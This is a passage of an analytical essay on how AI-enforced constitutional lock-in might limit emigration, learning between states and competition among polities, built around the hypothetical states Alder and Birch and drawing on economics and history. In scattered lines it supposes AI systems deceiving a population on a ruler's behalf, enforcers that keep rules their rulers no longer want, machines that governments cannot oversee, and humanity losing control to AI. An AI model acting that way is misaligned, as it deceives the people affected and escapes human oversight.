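The philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman defends this asymmetry. *The Right to Emigrate* (Sharp 2023) explains that Wellman treats citizenship as a form of association, like marriage. A citizen may leave her state, just as a wife may leave her husband. But states also have freedom of association, he argues, so they may refuse newcomers, much as anyone may refuse a marriage proposal. Some critics doubt that states have this freedom. Others point out that a divorced person can stay single, while an emigrant has to live in some state.

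Sharp argues that being able to leave makes people's unequal relationship with their rulers less objectionable, and that this gives other states some duty to admit them. He imagines a world with one enormous country, Macroland, and a few tiny ones. If Macroland closes its border, its citizens lose very few places to live, but it still wrongs them by confining them. The same would apply to a polity that ruled a thousand star systems, because its residents might have more variety than anyone on Earth today and still be unable to escape its laws.

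Admission can be temporary. The US government has only postponed the removal of some Hong Kongers, and in October 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill to offer them permanent residence. Hong Kong Watch's *New US bill would offer permanent residence to Hong Kongers* (2026) reports that arrests of people whose removal had been postponed were continuing.

AI could make hosts richer without necessarily making them more willing to take people in. Suppose AI earns Birch $50 billion a year, which its million citizens share equally, and Birch admits all 100,000 believers. If the newcomers get full shares, each citizen's income falls by about 9%, from $50,000 to about $45,500. The percentage loss is the same if profits grow tenfold. If the newcomers instead get a fixed $20,000 each, they cost 4% of the original profits, but only 0.4% after the tenfold growth. Greater wealth therefore makes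 it much easier for hosts to support refugees at a basic level, but doesn't make it easier to accept them as equals.

AI would also remove a common reason for admitting immigrants, which is the need for workers. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. These governments admitted them to work, and have given very few of them citizenship. If machines did the work, a similar state might admit hardly anyone, however rich it became.

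Lock-in could make host countries more willing to accept immigrants, or less. Birch's citizens might worry less about immigrants who disagreed with them if no majority could change the constitution. But Birch could also lock in a closed border, perhaps at a moment when its people were afraid of outsiders. That fear might be justified if Alder could design loyal agents and send them disguised as refugees. Asylum for small numbers of persecuted people seems more likely to survive than immigration on the scale of nineteenth-century America. If all 100,000 believers applied at once, Birch might well refuse most of them.

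### Staying out of reach

Emigrants are not always safe once they arrive, because some governments pursue critics abroad. Freedom House's *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) recorded 126 new physical incidents of this transnational repression in 2025, including killings, assaults and kidnappings, bringing the total since 2014 to 1,375. At least 54 governments have been responsible, with China the most active in 2025. Governments used alerts from INTERPOL, the international police organization, in 11 of that year's incidents, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Reform on paper*.

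The trend is unclear. An AFP report in The Jakarta Post is headlined *Transnational repression worsened last year* (2026), and six governments joined the list for the first time. But the number of incidents Freedom House recorded fell by about a fifth from 160 in 2024. Either change might reflect better or worse reporting, because the database probably captures only a small fraction of cases. The risk to an ordinary emigrant appears low, but a few attacks on well-known exiles can frighten many others into silence.

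An exile's safety depends a lot on the host. Over half of the incidents in 2025 took place in Southeast Asia and East Africa, where Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan say authoritarian governments were working together. Immigration officials in some countries also send exiles back despite the danger. Believers would therefore be safer in a polity that disliked Alder than in one that wanted favors from it.

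A government can harm emigrants without sending anyone after them. Belarus refuses to renew exiles' passports abroad, and Nicaragua has stripped critics of their citizenship. Some governments also ban emigrants' relatives from traveling. In June 2026, China promised to "prevent and rectify" unlawful restrictions on relatives of people involved in crimes, but Amnesty International's *EU action needed to end China’s exit bans targeting human rights defenders* argues that new regulations undermine such promises.

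AI would make it cheaper for Alder to follow every emigrant's posts, recognize faces in photographs of protests, and threaten people in their own language. Hosts could use AI to detect some of this. But even a host with excellent defenses could not protect an emigrant's mother who was still in Alder.

### Copying a mind out

A digital mind is one that runs on a computer, such as a conscious AI system or a detailed emulation of a human brain. None is known to exist, but if one did, it could leave a polity as a file, which is much easier to smuggle out than a person.

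Suppose Mira, a digital believer living in Alder, secretly sends a copy of herself to Birch. The copy remembers Mira's whole life and can now worship freely, but the original is still in Alder and under the ban. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and both versions are psychologically continuous with the Mira who decided to send the copy. She might therefore regard the copy's freedom as partly her own. But this does not help the Mira who remains, because copying added a free person to the world without freeing her.

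Mira fully escapes only if Alder deletes the original and every backup, which Birch could hardly verify. Some people would also consider the deletion a death. Alder has no economic reason to cooperate, since the original can keep working after the copy leaves. Alder might prefer to hold the original hostage and punish her for anything the copy says in Birch.

A digital mind might not trust a chance to escape. Finnveden and colleagues note in a Forethought report that developers could test AI systems in many simulated situations, including ones designed to elicit bad behavior. Alder could test Mira's loyalty with a simulated chance to escape, and she might not be able to tell it from a real one.

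Birch would have its own doubts about admitting her. MacAskill expects that people who understood digital minds well enough could precisely edit those minds' beliefs, so Alder might have altered the copy before it left. If she could copy herself, she might also become a million residents as fast as Birch could supply the computers. Birch might require all her copies to share one vote and one income, or forbid her to make more.

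### Heading for empty space

Settlers who went where nobody lived would not need anyone to admit them. But they would have to leave before existing polities claimed all the territory within reach, and a dominant power could stop them at the launch site.

Biological settlers would also find it hard to leave for another star without the backing of a rich polity. A ship for 1,000 people might weigh 100,000 tonnes. To reach 1% of the speed of light, it would need about 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules, roughly three-quarters of the energy the world now uses in a year, before counting fuel, waste and braking. At that speed, it would take 420 years to reach the nearest star. A one-kilogram probe carrying digital minds would need only a hundred-millionth as much energy, so exit into space would be far easier for digital minds than for people.

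Most people who live in space may have gone with their government's approval, and may find it harder to leave than people on Earth do. Each person needs about 0.8 kilograms of oxygen a day, and the astrobiologist Charles Cockell has warned that whoever controls a settlement's air will have great power over its residents. They cannot walk to the next town, and a ruler could present almost any restriction as a safety measure. David Hume made a related point in 1748 against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man who had been carried aboard a ship asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea.

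Separate air supplies and spare ships would weaken this control, as long as the ruler's AI systems did not maintain them. Believers who built a settlement with both and escaped Alder could live by their own rules. But they might lock in those rules too, and their children would be born into the settlement without having chosen it.

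## Would a locked-in polity learn from a better one?

Most of Alder's believers would still live under the ban even if a few thousand of them reached Birch or founded their own settlement. Those who stayed would need Alder to change, and its rulers might change it if they saw how well tolerance worked in Birch. Governments often borrow from abroad, and have adopted vaccines, railways, central banks and whole constitutions this way, but a locked-in polity would find some of these much easier to accept than others.

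### Means and ends

A government copies means when it adopts a better way of getting what it already wants, such as a new crop or a tax that is harder to evade. It copies ends when it changes what it wants or who gets to decide. Alder has good reason to copy means. If Birch invents a cheaper battery, Alder's AI systems can use it to serve Alder's constitution better. The same systems would resist copying Birch's tolerance, because their job is to preserve the ban.

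In the past, polities that borrowed foreign techniques often took on foreign goals as well. In 1898 the Chinese official Zhang Zhidong recommended keeping Chinese learning as the foundation and using Western learning for practical purposes. He built a modern army in Hubei province on this principle, and in 1911 soldiers from that army started the revolution that ended the Qing dynasty. People had to learn the foreign techniques, and some also read other foreign books. An AI system could read every engineering manual in Birch and pass on only the designs, so a locked-in polity could use Birch's techniques without exposing its people to Birch's other ideas.

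Bad values might also become less of a handicap. In the Forethought report on lock-in, Finnveden and colleagues consider it fairly plausible that AI systems will be equally good at practical tasks whatever their final goals. If so, a cruel polity could run a factory copied from elsewhere as well as a kind polity could.

How much Alder could learn depends on what it has locked in. Suppose its founders banned the religion because they thought it caused riots. If they locked in public peace as a goal and left the ban as an ordinary law, fifty years without riots in Birch would be a reason to repeal the ban.

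| What Alder has locked in | When it could copy Birch's tolerance | What it would still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The ban itself | Never | Tolerance, whatever its results |
| Public peace as a goal | If tolerance prevents riots | Any freedom that leads to more riots |
| Rule by one party | If the party feels safe | Competitive elections |
| Decisions by majority vote | If voters want it | An end to voting |

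A polity that refuses to copy another's goals can still improve a great deal. After Mao, China moved toward a market economy and hundreds of millions of people escaped poverty, though they still could not vote the Communist Party out of power.

### Learning from other countries' growth

The best quantitative evidence that governments learn from each other concerns market reforms. Margaret Thatcher recalled two ministers from another country telling her that if she managed to roll back socialism, others would follow. Buera, Monge-Naranjo and Primiceri (2011) turn this idea into a model in *Learning the Wealth of Nations* and fit it to the postwar record. Their earlier version (2010) gives the details.

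Each year, every government in the model chooses between market-oriented policies and state intervention. It chooses markets if

M − S > K

where M is the growth rate it expects under markets, S is the growth rate it expects under state intervention, and K is the political cost of markets. A government that expects 3% growth with markets and 2% without them will choose markets if K is half a percentage point, but not if K is two points.

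Governments do not know the true growth rates, so they start with a guess and revise it every year by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence. They give more weight to nearby countries, whose experience seems more relevant. The estimated correlation between the effects governments expect a policy to have in two countries is about 0.85 if their capitals are 1,000 kilometers apart and about 0.5 if they are 5,000 kilometers apart.

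The data cover 133 countries from 1950 to 2001. A country counts as market-oriented if it meets five criteria, including average tariffs below 40% and no state monopoly on major exports. About 30% of countries met all five in 1950 and almost 80% did in 2001, with most of the rise after 1985. In the model, governments switched late because state-run economies grew faster than expected in the 1950s and early 1960s, which confirmed governments' faith in them. The slump of the late 1970s and 1980s then hit these economies harder, and governments changed their minds.

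The model correctly predicts almost 97% of policy choices, but this is easy because countries changed course in only about 2% of the yearly observations. Predicting when they changed is much harder. The table shows the share of changes that different versions of the model predicted.

| Version of the model | In the exact year | Within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 5% | 14% | 25% |
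| Learning | 26% | 54% | 77% |
| No learning, with a worldwide trend | 51% | 66% | 70% |
| Learning, with a worldwide trend | 58% | 75% | 87% |

Learning makes a very large difference in the first two rows, but much less once the model includes a trend common to all countries. Buera and colleagues argue that the trend merely captures what learning explains, and that the version with learning alone does better on a standard test that penalizes extra parameters. But the trend could also reflect pressure from international lenders, which their model leaves out, or the collapse of the Soviet Union. The study therefore makes it likely that governments learned from each other, but it doesn't show how much of the change was due to learning.

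The evidence is also only about how governments pursue growth, because the model assumes that they all want it and takes political systems as given. If Alder's constitution forbade private trade forever, K would in effect be infinite, and no amount of growth in Birch would be enough to change Alder's policy.

Governments in the model also don't always learn good lessons. In the 1950s they looked at accurate figures and concluded that state intervention worked better. Another shock on the scale of the Great Depression would lead roughly 5 to 10% of market-oriented countries to return to state intervention. If AI-run dictatorships grew faster than democracies for thirty years, governments like these would start copying them.

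### How the Soviet elite lost its faith

The demonstration effect is the pressure a government faces when its people or officials see that life is better elsewhere. It could change a government's goals as well as its methods if it made rulers doubt their own system. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in a 2008 book chapter on totalitarianism that Western prosperity made the Soviet elite doubt theirs.

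In a preview of the chapter for the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan remarked that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they did not last long. In a later Econlib post (2010), he blamed the Soviet collapse on leaders such as Gorbachev, who he said were too half-hearted to do what staying in power required. He wrote that Stalin would have seen even a visit to the West as a threat, murdering the active dissidents first and working his way up to anyone who had ever been there.

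The Soviet Union was unusually vulnerable to such comparisons because it had promised to win them. PONARS's *How the Soviet Elite Lost Faith in Socialism in the 1980s* (2014), an essay from a network of scholars who study Russia and its neighbors, quotes Lenin's 1919 prediction that socialism would defeat capitalism by making labor more productive. This seemed plausible from the 1920s to the 1960s, when the Soviet Union and Japan were the only major developing countries that partly closed the gap with the West. When Soviet progress stalled, the system was falling short of the standard Lenin had set for it.

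The sociologist Paul Hollander's explanation gives foreigners a much smaller role. According to First Things' *Political Will and Personal Belief*, he thinks privileged officials gave up on communism because they could no longer ignore the gap between its ideals and drab Soviet reality, which they could see without leaving Moscow. The two accounts are compatible, since an official who knows how people live in Paris may find Moscow drabber. But it is very hard to find out what shook the private beliefs of a few thousand officials. North Korea's leaders know that South Korea is far richer, yet they have not reformed.

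Even if Caplan is right, the same thing might not happen in Alder. The Soviet system depended on officials who believed in it or were at least willing to kill for it. Alder's rulers might lose their faith after a visit to Birch, but its AI enforcers would still follow the locked constitution. If Alder restarted the original AI system from storage and told it how rich Birch had become, the news would affect its decisions only if the constitution made wealth a reason for anything.

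### West German television

Ordinary people may react to a better society differently from officials. East Germans could see one every evening, because West German television reached most of their country. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, found that watching it increased support for the East German regime, contrary to what many scholars had assumed.

Hills and distance kept West German television out of most of the Dresden district, in the southeast of East Germany, which made it possible to compare people there with people who could receive it. Between November 1988 and February 1989, a state research institute surveyed 3,564 people in eight districts, mostly teenagers and young adults, who put unmarked questionnaires into a sealed urn. In the Dresden district, 64% of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2% elsewhere.

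People who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch, so Kern and Hainmueller used location as an instrumental variable, the same method as the Swedish emigration study. They compared average support between districts and divided the difference by 0.62, because location determined whether about 62% of people watched. If support were 0.12 points higher outside Dresden, for example, the effect on those people would be about 0.19 points.

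The comparison works only if Dresden was otherwise like the rest of East Germany. It had similar living conditions and had voted much like other districts in 1946, before television arrived. Few people could have moved for better reception, since East Germans moved to another county only about once in a lifetime.

Watching West German television raised support for the regime by about 0.2 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale, after controlling for age, gender and parents' occupations. Viewers felt more attached to East Germany, believed more in Marxism-Leninism and were happier with how the government used its power. The likely reason is that they watched for fun. Television raised satisfaction with leisure activities by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. It may also have made West Germany look less attractive by showing crime and unemployment, but the evidence for this is weaker.

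Applications to emigrate show the same pattern. Within the Dresden district, counties without West German television had about 6 applications per 1,000 residents a year between 1985 and 1988, and counties with at least some reception had fewer than 3. Residents of the town of Weissenberg illegally put up a satellite dish. When the authorities told them to take it down, the mayor and local party officials objected that people had become more content and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. The party leadership legalized almost all private dishes in August 1988.

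The viewers' contentment did not save the regime, which fell fifteen months later. *Opium for the Masses* covers mainly young people, and television was only one influence on them. East Berlin had excellent reception but had the second-highest rate of applications among the eight districts.

But television does not seem to have caused the revolution either. The Monkey Cage (2011), a political science blog, describes a later study in which Kern matched counties with and without West German television and found no evidence that it had spurred the uprising. People without the signal could still listen to Western radio, however, so neither study shows what would have happened if East Germans had known nothing about the West.

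Foreign television did change some attitudes. A dissertation by Hartmann finds that it made East Germans more worried about pollution, which their own media concealed, and less hostile to foreigners. *A Tear in the Iron Curtain* finds that after reunification, East Germans who had been able to watch it spent more on the kinds of goods Western channels had advertised, though the difference had vanished by 1998. Foreign media can therefore affect what people worry about and buy while making them more satisfied with their government.

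### News that students did not look for

East Germans had little choice of channels, whereas internet users who get past the censor can find almost any information. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested whether students in Beijing with that access would go straight to the news their government hides.

The experiment ran from 2015 to 2017 and involved 1,400 university students, according to a Stanford summary, SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* Chen and Yang gave some of them, chosen at random, 18 months of free access to tools for getting around censorship. For four of those months, they also encouraged some of these students to visit blocked Western news sites. They could see which foreign websites the students used.

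Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information, but those who were also encouraged to read it did, and they kept reading after the encouragement stopped. The news changed their knowledge, beliefs and plans. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes tools for avoiding censorship, access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile across all the outcomes. These students became more skeptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy. They were also more likely to plan to leave China, according to the American Economic Association.

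The students also told others what they had learned, but not many. If 1,000 informed students each told 0.2 other people on average, and those people each told 0.2 more, and so on, the news would reach 1,250 people in total and then stop spreading. It would keep spreading only if each person told at least one other on average. Chen and Yang fitted a model to their results and concluded that China's censorship could survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access.

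The Beijing experiment helps to explain the East German one, although students at top universities are hardly typical and planning to leave is not the same as leaving or protesting. The East German television viewers mostly wanted entertainment and became more content, whereas the Beijing students who read the news became less content and more interested in leaving. A demonstration effect seems to require people to pay attention to how others live, and access alone does not lead most people to do so.

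AI could help a government keep its people's attention off other polities. East Germany depended on foreign shows because its own were dull. Alder could generate endless excellent entertainment, tailored to each resident, in which nobody mentions Birch. Sania and colleagues note that governments already use algorithms to censor at scale and AI to spread disinformation. Alder might need less of either than one would expect, because an AI assistant could answer questions about Birch truthfully but never bring the subject up, and most residents might never ask.

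The experiment also gives some reason for hope. Four months of encouragement had lasting effects, and a patient AI tutor could give everyone in Alder the same encouragement at little cost. But someone other than Alder's government would have to provide the tutor.

### Copying the tools of control

Rulers study their neighbors too, and many of them most want to learn how to stay in power. Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems that police, military and other authorities use in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found features that make such systems useful for repression in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected these features to differ significantly between the two. Governments combined administrative records and gave them to the police, officials ignored safeguards meant to restrain them, and systems recorded traits that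 identify members of vulnerable groups.

These similarities do not prove that governments copied each other, since police forces with similar problems may find similar solutions. But surveillance technology is sold internationally, and the same tools, such as facial recognition cameras, evidently work in very different political systems.

Surveillance spreads easily because governments can use it for almost any purpose. An autocracy buys it to catch dissidents, but a democracy might buy it to catch thieves. In either case, it gives whoever runs it more power over everyone else. A government that adopts a neighbor's surveillance could therefore end up with the neighbor's distribution of power without ever deciding to change its own.

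Lock-in could protect a good polity from copying a worse one. If Birch's constitution permanently forbids mass surveillance, a frightened majority can't copy Alder's system after a terrorist attack. Finnveden and colleagues argue more generally that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run. But lock-in also keeps bad polities from learning from better ones. Whether the world gains overall depends partly on how many polities are good when they lock themselves in.

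Some people doubt that AI will make rulers more secure. The legal theorist Scott Veitch, in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), argues that even the strictest authoritarian states will be unable to control AI. Autonomous AI agents are not legal persons, punishment does not deter them, and some already manage money on decentralized computer networks that no government runs. States also come to depend on AI systems they cannot oversee. Veitch compares the problem to a market crash or air pollution, which even the most powerful autocrat cannot stop at the border.

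This is an argument from legal theory, without data. Dictators have often controlled things that were not legal persons, such as printing presses, by seizing the equipment. Dependence is a more serious problem. If Veitch is right about it, rulers could not rely on AI to enforce a constitution, and there would be few locked-in polities. But a government that loses control of its machines has not learned from a better neighbor, and its residents might just get a different master.

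A more mundane difficulty is that AI systems become capable by training on an enormous range of writing, so a system that can design Alder's batteries may also be able to produce the best arguments for religious freedom. Alder could train it not to produce them, but would have to be sure the training had worked.

### What isolation costs

A polity that shuts out unwelcome ideas may also lose useful knowledge. Goldstein and Salib argue that much of the knowledge an economy needs is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot put it into words. Markets reveal it through what people choose to buy at various prices. AI may help planners process information, but only information that people have revealed. Goldstein and Salib also credit democracies with correcting their own mistakes, and point out that Soviet planning ended in stagnation and collapse. If they are right, a society that avoids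 unwelcome truths should fall behind one that faces them.

How far a locked-in polity falls behind depends on which truths it avoids. If isolation slows Alder's growth by one percentage point a year, an open Birch that starts equally rich will be about 2.7 times as rich as Alder after a century and almost 150 times as rich after five centuries. If isolation slows growth by only a hundredth of a point a year, Birch will be just 5% richer after five centuries.

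Ignoring prices is expensive, and so was the Soviet Union's rejection of genetics. The party preferred Trofim Lysenko's theories, which held back Soviet biology and agriculture for decades. But Alder could let markets set the price of bread, teach genetics and still ban a religion, at almost no cost to its economy. Kern and Hainmueller observed in 2009 that China welcomed the internet for business and entertainment while strictly controlling political content. China has since become one of the two leading powers in AI, so its selective openness has evidently not been ruinous.

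Autocracies have also suffered because officials lie to their superiors. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated the harvest, and the state took grain that people needed to survive. AI systems loyal to the ruler could report honestly to him while deceiving everyone else. Censorship would then do much less harm to the people who impose it.

The point about tacit knowledge also weakens as machines take over the economy. Planners need to learn what residents know and want only if residents still do much of the work or the government cares about pleasing them. AI systems might have local knowledge of their own, but Alder could use that knowledge by letting them trade in an internal market, without giving any resident more freedom.

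Alder could reduce its disadvantage further by letting Birch make the discoveries and copying the results. Once nobody had anything important left to invent, the gap would stop growing. Complete isolation is riskier. Finnveden and colleagues warn that an institution that halts technology too early might never leave Earth, and would end when the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. Even then, it could keep a religion banned for hundreds of millions of years.

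So Goldstein and Salib's argument is strong against a polity that refuses to learn anything, but weak against one that chooses carefully what it refuses to learn. Even when this refusal does great harm, it leads to reform only if the rulers mind the harm or a rival can exploit their weakness.

### Successful by whose standard?

All of this assumes that Alder would recognize Birch as more successful. Lenin chose the productivity of labor as the test of socialism, so Soviet officials could judge their system by comparing its output per worker with the West's. Alder's founders might choose a test that Birch cannot pass. If they care only about saving souls, Birch's long lives and high incomes won't persuade them that it is better, and they may even see its contented unbelievers as a reason not to copy it.

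Some standards would still let Alder learn. Suppose its constitution tells the AI to maximize the number of sincere followers of the official faith. After a century, 40% of Birch's residents follow that faith freely, while in Alder everyone attends services but only 20% believe. Birch has done better by Alder's own standard, so Alder's AI has a reason to lift the ban. It would do this for the sake of the official faith, and would bring the ban back if that would produce more sincere followers.

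This kind of learning requires a standard that someone can measure and that does not mention the rule being judged. An AI system could survey people's beliefs honestly if Alder allowed it, but it could not measure salvation. If the constitution defined success as obedience to the founders, keeping the ban would always count as success.

Polities might also learn that their standards are wrong. Finnveden and colleagues think it possible that all institutions that seriously pursued philosophy would eventually behave in much the same way, wherever they started. This could happen if there are moral truths that any careful reasoner would discover and accept. Alder might then come to agree with Birch through argument, even if Birch were poorer. But a government that feared this outcome could forbid its AI systems to think about such questions, and Alder's founders would have had good reason to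 do so.

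## Does rivalry between polities favor the better ones?

A government that forbids its AI systems to question its standards may never learn that those standards are wrong. But it could still lose people or territory to better neighbors, and the world could then improve even if no government ever did. Economists have a simple model in which people gain from choosing between governments that never change.

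### Sorting between fixed governments

In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), the economist Charles Tiebout asked how governments could find out how much residents value public goods, which are things people enjoy in common, such as parks and policing. If officials tax people according to how much they say they value these goods, people have a reason to understate the amount. Other economists had concluded that no market could solve this problem. Tiebout replied that people reveal what they want from local government when they choose where to live.

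Suppose 100 families live in two towns, 50 in each, and half the families in each town play golf. Only one town has a public golf course, which costs every family there $1,500 a year in tax. The course is worth $3,000 a year to a family that golfs and $500 to one that only enjoys the view. In that town, 25 families gain $1,500 each and 25 lose $1,000 each, for a net gain of $12,500. If the 25 families who don't play swap homes with the 25 golfing families in the other town, the net gain rises to $75,000. Everyone who moved is better off, though neither town has changed its policy.

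The full model makes seven assumptions, and several of them would probably fail in a world of locked-in polities.

| Tiebout's assumption | In a world of locked-in polities |
|---|---|
| People can move freely and know what they prefer | Many cannot get out of one polity or into another |
| They know what every community offers | Censors may hide it |
| There are many communities | There may be only a handful on Earth |
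| Everyone lives on dividends, so jobs tie nobody down | AI profits could make this true, if people can take their income with them |
| No community's services help or harm another | Weapons and dangerous research can harm everyone |
| Each community has a best size, because something such as its beach is in fixed supply | Probably true of land and energy |
| Communities below that size try to attract people | They have little reason to if AI does the work |

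Lock-in fits Tiebout's model well. He assumed that each community's taxes and services were absolutely fixed, and asked whether some real local governments should keep theirs fixed. A believer who moves to a locked-in Birch can be confident that it will still permit her religion in fifty years.

Tiebout's model gives people a good choice only if bad governments go out of business. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2024) sets out the usual argument that competition drives out local governments that waste money or enrich their officials, as it drives out inefficient firms, and that new ones form where demand is unmet. Tiebout thought a city manager whose costs were too high would soon be out of a job. Voters can dismiss a town's manager, and a firm without customers runs out of money. But a locked-in government that lives on the earnings of its AI systems faces neither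 threat, so it could lose nine-tenths of its residents and go on ruling the rest.

Competition between governments may work even if most people never move. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, argues that a minority of informed people who shop around can put enough pressure on local governments to benefit everyone. This works if a government has to offer everyone the same deal. An AI government that could predict who was likely to leave might cut those people's taxes and treat everyone else as badly as before.

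Moving can also harm those who stay. According to *The Distance between Buchanan's 'An Economic Theory of Clubs'*, the economist James Buchanan disagreed with Tiebout because he saw mobility as a cause of inefficiency. If 100 residents share the cost of a $1 million sea wall and 20 of them leave, each remaining resident's bill rises from $10,000 to $12,500. Those who leave have no reason to take this increase into account.

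### Migration toward better societies

In the golf example, both towns stay the same size. But if one polity is a better place to live, people will tend to move there and it will grow. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how cultures evolve, modeled this process in 2009. In their model, people move to societies that are richer, safer or more just. If they adopt local customs when they arrive, the beliefs and institutions that made those societies attractive spread without conquest.

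The anthropologist John Hawks explains in *How much was migration a creative force for culture change?* that the idea draws on an analogy with gene flow, in which migrants carry a useful gene into a population that lacked it. Immigrants might likewise bring useful ideas from Alder to Birch.

Suppose 2% of Alder's people move to Birch each year, 1% of Birch's people move to Alder, and everyone follows the rules of the place where they live. If each polity starts with a million people, Birch will end up with about 1.33 million and Alder with about 670,000. About 13,000 people will then move in each direction every year, so the populations will stay the same. Similarly, in Boyd and Richerson's model, when societies are good at preserving their own customs, the more attractive way of life always becomes more common but never eliminates the other.

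If migrants arrive faster than a society can absorb them, the outcome also depends on the societies' initial sizes. A small, attractive society next to a huge, unattractive one may take in so many people that its own customs disappear. *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* models an extreme case, in which a group whose members all cooperate is surrounded by people who do not. The group's success attracts outsiders who keep their old habits. Cooperation declines quickly at first, then more slowly as the group becomes less attractive, and eventually dies out.

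Lock-in could protect Birch from this, because newcomers could not vote away its constitution. A world of locked-in polities would therefore resemble the version of Boyd and Richerson's model in which differences last. Good polities could become much larger than bad ones, but the bad ones would survive.

The argument that rivalry favors better polities assumes that people move to polities that treat them well, but many migrants to the Gulf monarchies went for the wages. And if machines do most of the work, a polity that gains people may not gain much power.

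### Did rivalry make Europe rich?

Europe is the most famous example of progress through rivalry. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe became rich largely because nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire. Rome at its height ruled roughly four-fifths of Europe's people, and no later empire came close. Rulers with rivals had to bargain with the merchants and nobles who could finance them. People with unwelcome ideas could try another court. Columbus, for example, persuaded the rulers of Spain to pay for his voyage after the king of Portugal had refused.

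Geography may explain why Europe stayed divided. In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and three coauthors simulated states forming across Eurasia, with neighbors fighting and absorbing each other. China tended to unite in the simulation, while Europe tended to stay divided. The shape of the land was enough by itself to produce this result, and so was the location of good farmland, because northern China had a large fertile core from which one state could dominate the rest. The simulation does not test whether fragmentation made Europe rich.

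The claim that rivalry explains Europe's rise is hard to test because Europe is a single case. The continent was fragmented for about a thousand years before it pulled ahead of China. India was also fragmented for much of its history and did not industrialize first. Rivalry probably helped Europe, but it clearly wasn't enough on its own.

Much of the rivalry was violent. The sociologist Charles Tilly calculated that at least one great power was at war in about 95% of years in the sixteenth century and 78% in the eighteenth. He also estimated that Europe had some 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. The Thirty Years' War killed perhaps a fifth or more of the people of the Holy Roman Empire. Britain, one of the winners of this rivalry, spent roughly 75 to 85% of its eighteenth-century budgets on its armed forces and war debts.

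War did not reliably favor better governments either. In May 1791, Poland adopted one of the world's first modern written constitutions, partly to make itself strong enough to survive. By 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria had taken all its territory.

Some of Europe's rivalry was peaceful, and one case closely resembles Alder's. In 1685, Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France. At least 150,000 Protestants, known as Huguenots, fled the country even though emigration was illegal. Around 20,000 went to Brandenburg-Prussia, whose ruler offered them tax breaks. The economist Erik Hornung found that more than a century later, textile workshops were more productive in the Prussian towns where more Huguenots had settled. The emigrants had escaped and Prussia had gained at France's expense, but France gave Protestants no legal recognition until 1787. One reason Prussia's ruler welcomed the Huguenots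 was that he needed skilled workers and taxpayers, and AI might remove that need.

### Reform under threat

Governments sometimes reform because they fear conquest. The arrival of American warships in 1853 led Japan to return to guns and also to reform its institutions. The shogun's government gave in to foreign demands for access to Japanese ports, and in 1868 its opponents overthrew it and set out to make Japan strong enough to deal with the Western powers as an equal. Within ten years they had abolished the feudal domains, introduced conscription, made schooling compulsory and ended the privileges of the samurai, the warrior class.

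Japan also stopped enforcing its ban on Christianity. Secret Christian communities had survived for more than two centuries, and the new government at first sent over 3,000 of their members into internal exile. Western governments objected, and Japan wanted them to revise its unequal treaties. In 1873 the government took down the public notices of the ban and let the exiles go home.

But fear of conquest encouraged only reforms that made Japan stronger or pleased stronger countries. About 1% of the population could vote in the first parliamentary election, in 1890. Japan then used its new strength to conquer other countries, annexing Korea in 1910.

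A threat like this could not make Alder's assembly lift a ban that the constitution makes permanent. But the founders might have allowed an exception for cases where the polity would otherwise fall. A foreign threat would then be one of the few things that could end the ban, and defense-dominance would ensure that no such threat ever arose.

### When competition selects for power

Japan's rulers built schools partly because a strong country needed educated workers and soldiers. For this reason, better lives and greater power often went together, but they might not once AI does the work and the fighting.

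The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), criticizes what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep leading to better forms of life because it has done so before. The record so far may just be luck. Even if life died out on 99.9% of planets before producing intelligent beings, any beings who looked back on their history would be on one of the lucky planets and would see a long record of progress.

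Bostrom describes two ways competition could destroy what people value while technology continues to advance. In the first, human minds running on computers pay specialized programs to do their arithmetic, speak for them and eventually make their decisions. Minds that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient and lose out. The result might be an immensely rich civilization with nobody conscious in it. In the second, workers are still conscious, but humor, love and play have disappeared because drudgery is more competitive.

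He argues that today's comfortable lives depend on people having far fewer children than they could support. Digital minds could copy themselves in moments, and even settling space could not make room for them fast enough. A sphere expanding at the speed of light contains 8,000 times as much space after twenty centuries as after one. A population that doubles just once a century grows about 524,000-fold in that time, so each member's share of the space falls by more than 98%.

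In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may have spread this way. Early farmers were less well nourished and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but they lived more densely, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die.

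Assadi thinks any of three conditions could prevent such a future: a world government, very strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without all three, its probability has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

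If these probabilities are 70%, 60% and 50%, the chance is at least 21%, leaving aside the possibility that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. To get the bound below 1% without changing the first two figures, one would have to be about 98% sure that defenders will have a strong advantage. Assadi therefore thinks it would be a serious mistake to rule out an evolutionary future, but does not argue for a particular number.

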